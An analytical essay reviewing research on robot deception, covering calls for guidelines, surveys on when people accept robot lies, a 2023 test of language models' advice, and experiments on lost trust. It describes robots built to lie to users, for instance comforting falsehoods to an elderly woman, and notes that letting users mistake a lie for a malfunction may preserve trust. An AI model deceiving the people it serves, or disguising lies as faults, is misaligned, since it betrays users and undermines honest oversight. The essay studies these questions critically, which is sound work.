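In 2011 Wagner and Arkin described deception as a "potentially unethical capability" and warned that others could use their techniques for "nefarious purposes". They urged robot ethicists and professional societies to discuss proactively what regulations or guidelines, if any, should constrain designers. Arkin and colleagues repeated the appeal almost word for word in 2012.

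Neither article proposes a rule. Wagner and Arkin expected other people to develop the techniques anyway, which is a reason to start the discussion early. But in their 2011 article they also announced that they were working on a software release to encourage more research on robot deception. That plan is in tension with their call for discussion, because the tools could easily have become available before any rules existed.

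In his Technology and Society essay, Arkin goes further than the joint papers by suggesting that deceiving a panicking victim or a patient with dementia has a good intention behind it "even from a rights-based approach". This is a weak argument, because a right not to be deceived still holds when the deceiver means well, and Kant, whom Arkin cites, condemned lying in general. Arkin says he is not arguing for or against robot deception, and asks whether a good intention is enough to justify giving a robot the capacity to deceive. Cruz and colleagues also say they are not necessarily claiming that it is ethical for a robot to deceive a person.

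Arkin also wrote in 2018 that there were "absolutely no guidelines" for researchers in this area, which was a little too strong. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had already said in its principles of robotics, which the Sharkeys cite in a 2017 version, that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The Sharkeys call this a step in the right direction but want more detail about which deceptions are wrong and who is responsible for them.

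The European Union's 2024 AI Act has since banned purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act exempts military systems, and a lie that gets a patient to take the right pill would probably not be harmful enough to fall under the ban.

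## Does robot deception damage trust, and what will people accept?

Wagner and Arkin warned in 2009 that people may judge a robot that deceives too often as "unreliable or maleficent". Someone who finds a robot unreliable doubts its competence and may start checking what it tells her, while someone who finds it malicious distrusts its intentions and may not want it in the house. Wagner and Arkin expected a few uses, such as covert operations, to need a robot that deceives constantly, and many others to need one that never does. They designed their algorithm for robots that deceive occasionally. But they did not say how often is too often, and the warrant test does not factor in a robot's earlier deceptions.

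Wagner has also written about people who trust robots too much. In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) worried that children, parents and other caregivers might overtrust medical robots. They surveyed a small group of parents about robotic exoskeletons, and some answers suggested that parents would accept a risk because they expected the device to reduce it. In an essay from the same year, they suggested that a self-driving car could warn its driver about an uncertain left turn. People who overtrust a robot are unlikely to check what it tells them, so a lie is more likely to work on them and to do harm. A loss of trust therefore isn't always damage, since someone who catches a robot lying and trusts it less may be correcting a mistake.

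### Pills, swimming and a board game

Cruz and colleagues asked Americans what a person or a robot should do in situations where a falsehood might help someone learn. They ran three online surveys in January and February 2023 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each survey went to 100 people, and the researchers kept 86, 82 and 78 responses after discarding incomplete or irrelevant ones. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the second. The third also used a robot and added videos.

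Every participant considered four situations. In the first, an instructor gives a 70-year-old man false encouragement while he learns to sort his pills. In the second, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end. In the other two, the human or robot plays Connect 4 against a child or a 70-year-old, and might play badly on purpose or let the other player cheat. The researchers also varied whether the learner was calm or frustrated and how well they were doing, so each person answered several yes-or-no questions about each situation.

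| Share of answers accepting deception | By a human (text) | By a robot (text) | By a robot (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming lesson, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video of this scene) |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most respondents opposed deception where a mistake could cause serious injury. For pill sorting, 76 percent opposed deception by a human, 86 percent by a robot in the text survey, and 77 percent by a robot on video. Among those who ruled it out completely, the most common reason was that a mistake with pills can kill, which about half gave in the human survey and more than 60 percent in each robot survey.

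Trust was a bigger concern in the swimming lesson. Among people who ruled out deception by a human teacher, 37.5 percent said the child might come to distrust adults, and the same share called the method cruel or traumatic. In the text survey, when the teacher was a robot, a third said the child might learn to distrust robots or teachers.

People disagreed about whether deception was acceptable in the board game. Those who accepted it said it was only a game, or that the other player would have more fun. The objections depended on the other player's age. People said a child would not learn to play properly or lose gracefully, while some thought letting an older adult win was patronising. Wagner's accounting does not capture this last objection, because the older player gains from the deception.

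### Do people hold robots to a stricter standard?

The percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. The 613 answers about a human pill-sorting instructor came from 86 people, or about seven each. One person's answers are unlikely to be independent, but the tests of whether a majority accepted or opposed deception treat them as independent, which overstates the certainty. This hardly affects the large majorities against deception in the pill and swimming cases, but it does affect smaller differences.

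Cruz and colleagues report no difference between the two text surveys and conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a human. However, their counts show that acceptance was about ten points lower for the robot in the pill and swimming cases, and twenty points lower when the robot let a child win. By a rough calculation, the ten-point gaps could easily be due to chance if each person's answers about a situation were all the same. Even then, a twenty-point gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

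The swimming lesson is a reason to be careful with that gap too. The researchers made no video of it, to avoid putting a child in danger, so people in both robot surveys read only a text description. Acceptance still rose from 18 to 33 percent. The videos of the other scenes may have influenced people, or the two groups may have differed from the start. If groups can differ by fifteen points on apparently the same question, a twenty-point gap is weak evidence that the robot made the difference, and the surveys don't establish whether people are stricter with robots.

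The effect of video is also uncertain, because the percentages Cruz and colleagues report don't match the counts in their tables. They write that 62 percent rejected the robot's deception in the board games after watching videos, compared with 37 percent in each text survey. Based on the counts, the figures are 49 percent for the video survey, 45 percent for the robot text survey and 33 percent for the human text survey.

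They also conclude that risk and age influence what people accept, although they warned earlier in the paper that their scenarios were too different to support such comparisons. Besides the age of the person deceived, the pill and swimming cases differ in how soon that person discovers the deception. The patient may not notice false praise for weeks, while the child finds out that the promise was false as soon as she enters the water.

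Cruz and colleagues hope that such data could inform a robot's ethical decisions, if someone first establishes that deception is justifiable in specific circumstances. They are right to add that condition, since a lie can be wrong even if most people approve of it. The data would give a robot little guidance on the child's board game, where answers split 51 to 49. The respondents, whose average age was about 40, were also judging on other people's behalf. Nobody asked children or patients learning to sort pills what they would want a robot to tell them.

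### What language models advised in 2023

Rogers and colleagues put the same situations to six language models in October 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Cohere's Coral. Each model answered once per situation, in a separate conversation. The 82 people in their comparison seem to be the respondents to the second Cruz survey, since the date, numbers and demographics match. If so, the human answers are not new evidence.

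In the high-risk cases, the models that answered almost always agreed with most people that the robot should not give false information. GPT-3.5 made one exception, when the child was calm and the robot was confident. Claude declined to answer the yes-or-no questions about the swimming lesson, and Coral declined to answer any questions.

The models' answers matched people's less closely for the board games. People were more willing to let the robot lose on purpose, especially to a frustrated player, while most of the models recommended fair play. GPT-4's answers were closest to the human majority's and differed only twice, both times recommending that the robot play badly after a child had made a poor move. Only 54 and 52 percent of people opposed this.

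Rogers and colleagues worry that models with such strict views would make socially awkward robots, though they acknowledge that a model stricter than people about lying might be safer. Their evidence for a clear human norm is weak. They write that most people thought it always acceptable to throw the game for an older adult, but the figure they give is 39 percent, with another 32 percent saying it depended on the circumstances. Much newer models have since replaced all six. With only one answer per situation, the study also can't show whether the old ones would have given the same advice twice.

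### Approving of a lie

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, found a lie that people on average approved of. They gave each of 498 people one of three short stories, each written to match one of Danaher's three kinds of deception. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. Wagner commented on the study before data collection but did not co-write it.

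| What the robot does | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is alive | +23 | 62 |
| A robot in a shop claims to be in pain while moving a heavy object | −39 | 60 |
| A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rented home | −75 | 78 |

Participants considered the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the robot's false claim of pain, yet they approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the claim of pain. This is hard to reconcile with Wagner's view that a prosocial lie isn't deceptive. Participants seem to have thought that the robot did deceive Maria and that it was right to.

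The order of approval better fits another part of Wagner's theory, his classification of lies by who benefits. Maria benefits from the lie about her husband. The owner of the rented home benefits from the recordings, and the robot's claim of pain leaves a human colleague to do its work. Since only one story represented each kind of deception, we can't tell from the results whether approval depended on Danaher's categories or simply on who benefited.

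Opinions about Maria varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points around the average of 23. When Rosero and colleagues asked people to justify the lie, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, while ten said nothing justified it. Fifty-eight people said nothing justified the secret recording.

People also blamed different parties depending on the story. About 80 percent of those who read about the recording thought someone besides the robot had been deceptive, usually the owner. Of those who read about Maria, 79 percent named nobody besides the robot. Designers choose to let a robot tell comforting lies, but people may be slow to hold them responsible when a lie seems kind.

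Both lies are kind, but people approve of lying to Maria and oppose false praise for the man sorting pills, probably because of what each listener could do with the truth. Maria can do nothing about her husband's death, so the truth would mostly bring her grief. The man needs to know about his mistakes because one of them could poison him. False praise also defeats the purpose of the lesson. In the video survey, 24 percent of those who ruled it out said that he would not learn the task if the robot lied to him. The two studies asked different people different questions, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

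A lie that gets an Alzheimer's patient to take her medicine falls between these cases, because it may comfort her but also influences her medical treatment. Neither study tested such a lie or one told to a panicking disaster victim.

*Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on human-robot interaction by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, describes a 2016 experiment by Jaeeun Shim and Arkin. Shim and Arkin asked 34 people, with an average age of 69, whether they could accept deception by a robot in settings that included medicine and search and rescue. Acceptance was slightly higher than for general statements about robot deception. But the questions specified that the robot would deceive strictly for people's benefit, and whether a deception is for people's benefit is usually in dispute.

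### When people discover the lie

Vignettes about Maria can't show how people react when a robot lies to them. In Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?*, Rosero says that vignettes provide a baseline and that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more. Esposito and colleagues looked for studies that measured the effects on the people whom the robot deceived, rather than on observers. They reviewed 16 studies published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total.

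The studies they describe generally found that trust fell when people noticed the deception, and include examples of both judgments in the 2009 warning. In an experiment by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game. They rated it as less trustworthy, friendly and kind, but no less intelligent, so they apparently objected to its character.

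Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi, who also worked on the review, had a robot give wrong suggestions in a memory card game. Their 37 participants rated the robot less reliable and became less willing to take its advice. This is weaker evidence about deception, because unintentional bad advice would presumably have the same effect.

People do not always recognise a lie as a lie. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors against 73 university students. When the robot changed its hand gesture after seeing the student's, the students called this cheating and said the robot wanted to win. When it announced the wrong result, they more often thought that it had made a mistake or that its programming was faulty. A robot that lies in words may therefore seem unreliable rather than malicious, which would damage trust in its competence more than trust in its honesty.

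Rogers, Webber and Howard put people in a driving simulation in which a robotic assistant lied about police on the road. When the drivers learned of the lie, their trust fell, whatever apology they received. This happened both in a live experiment with 20 people and in an online one with 341.

The review is unclear about which apology worked best online. Its text says trust was lowest when the robot apologised without admitting that it had lied, but its results table says the *change* in trust was lowest in that condition, which would mean that this apology best limited the damage. The second reading seems more likely, since the comparison was between changes in trust. If so, a designer who wants to keep users' trust has a reason to let them mistake a lie for a malfunction.

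Vázquez and colleagues tested a robot referee that secretly evened out the wins among 24 students playing a whack-a-mole game. Trust fell when a deceptive round followed an honest one and rose when the deceptive round came first. Learning about the deception did not make the students less willing to play again, perhaps because little was at stake and the robot had no favourite.

None of these experiments shows how often a robot can deceive people before they no longer accept it. One lie was enough to reduce trust in the driving simulation, while the students with the referee were willing to play again. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and they did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things.

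There is least evidence about lies meant to help the listener, the kind that interests Wagner most. In Shim and Arkin's experiment, participants did a task that combined movement and thinking, and the robot responded to some of their wrong answers with a gesture of happy surprise. This false praise did not improve their performance, though they seem to have found the task less frustrating.

Winkle and colleagues found larger benefits from a robot that told people it was pleased to exercise with them, or that it shared their preferences. People did more repetitions than with a robot that made no social conversation, and they rated the friendlier robots as more trustworthy. Most thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way. This suggests that some kinds of pretence can increase trust, at least while people don't feel misled. It is much weaker evidence of how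 a patient would react if she discovered that a robot had lied to her about her husband.

Warning people that a robot may lie is an obvious safeguard, but it may also reduce their trust. Cruz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rogers and Howard in which trust fell when a robot merely suggested that it could lie, even though the participants never found out whether it did. Anyone who writes the guidelines that Wagner and Arkin asked for would have to decide whether such a warning is worth the loss of trust. There is a strong argument for giving it, because trust that depends on people not knowing what a robot can do is close to the overtrust that Wagner worries about.

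In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose as a compromise that a robot telling a helpful lie should also give small, seemingly involuntary signs of lying. They hope these signs would make the robot more transparent and limit the loss of trust, and they suggest testing the idea on students in a problem-solving game. But a listener who recognises the signs will probably not believe the lie, and one who misses them learns nothing from them. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that people's signs of lying are inconsistent and hard to detect, so many listeners would miss the robot's.
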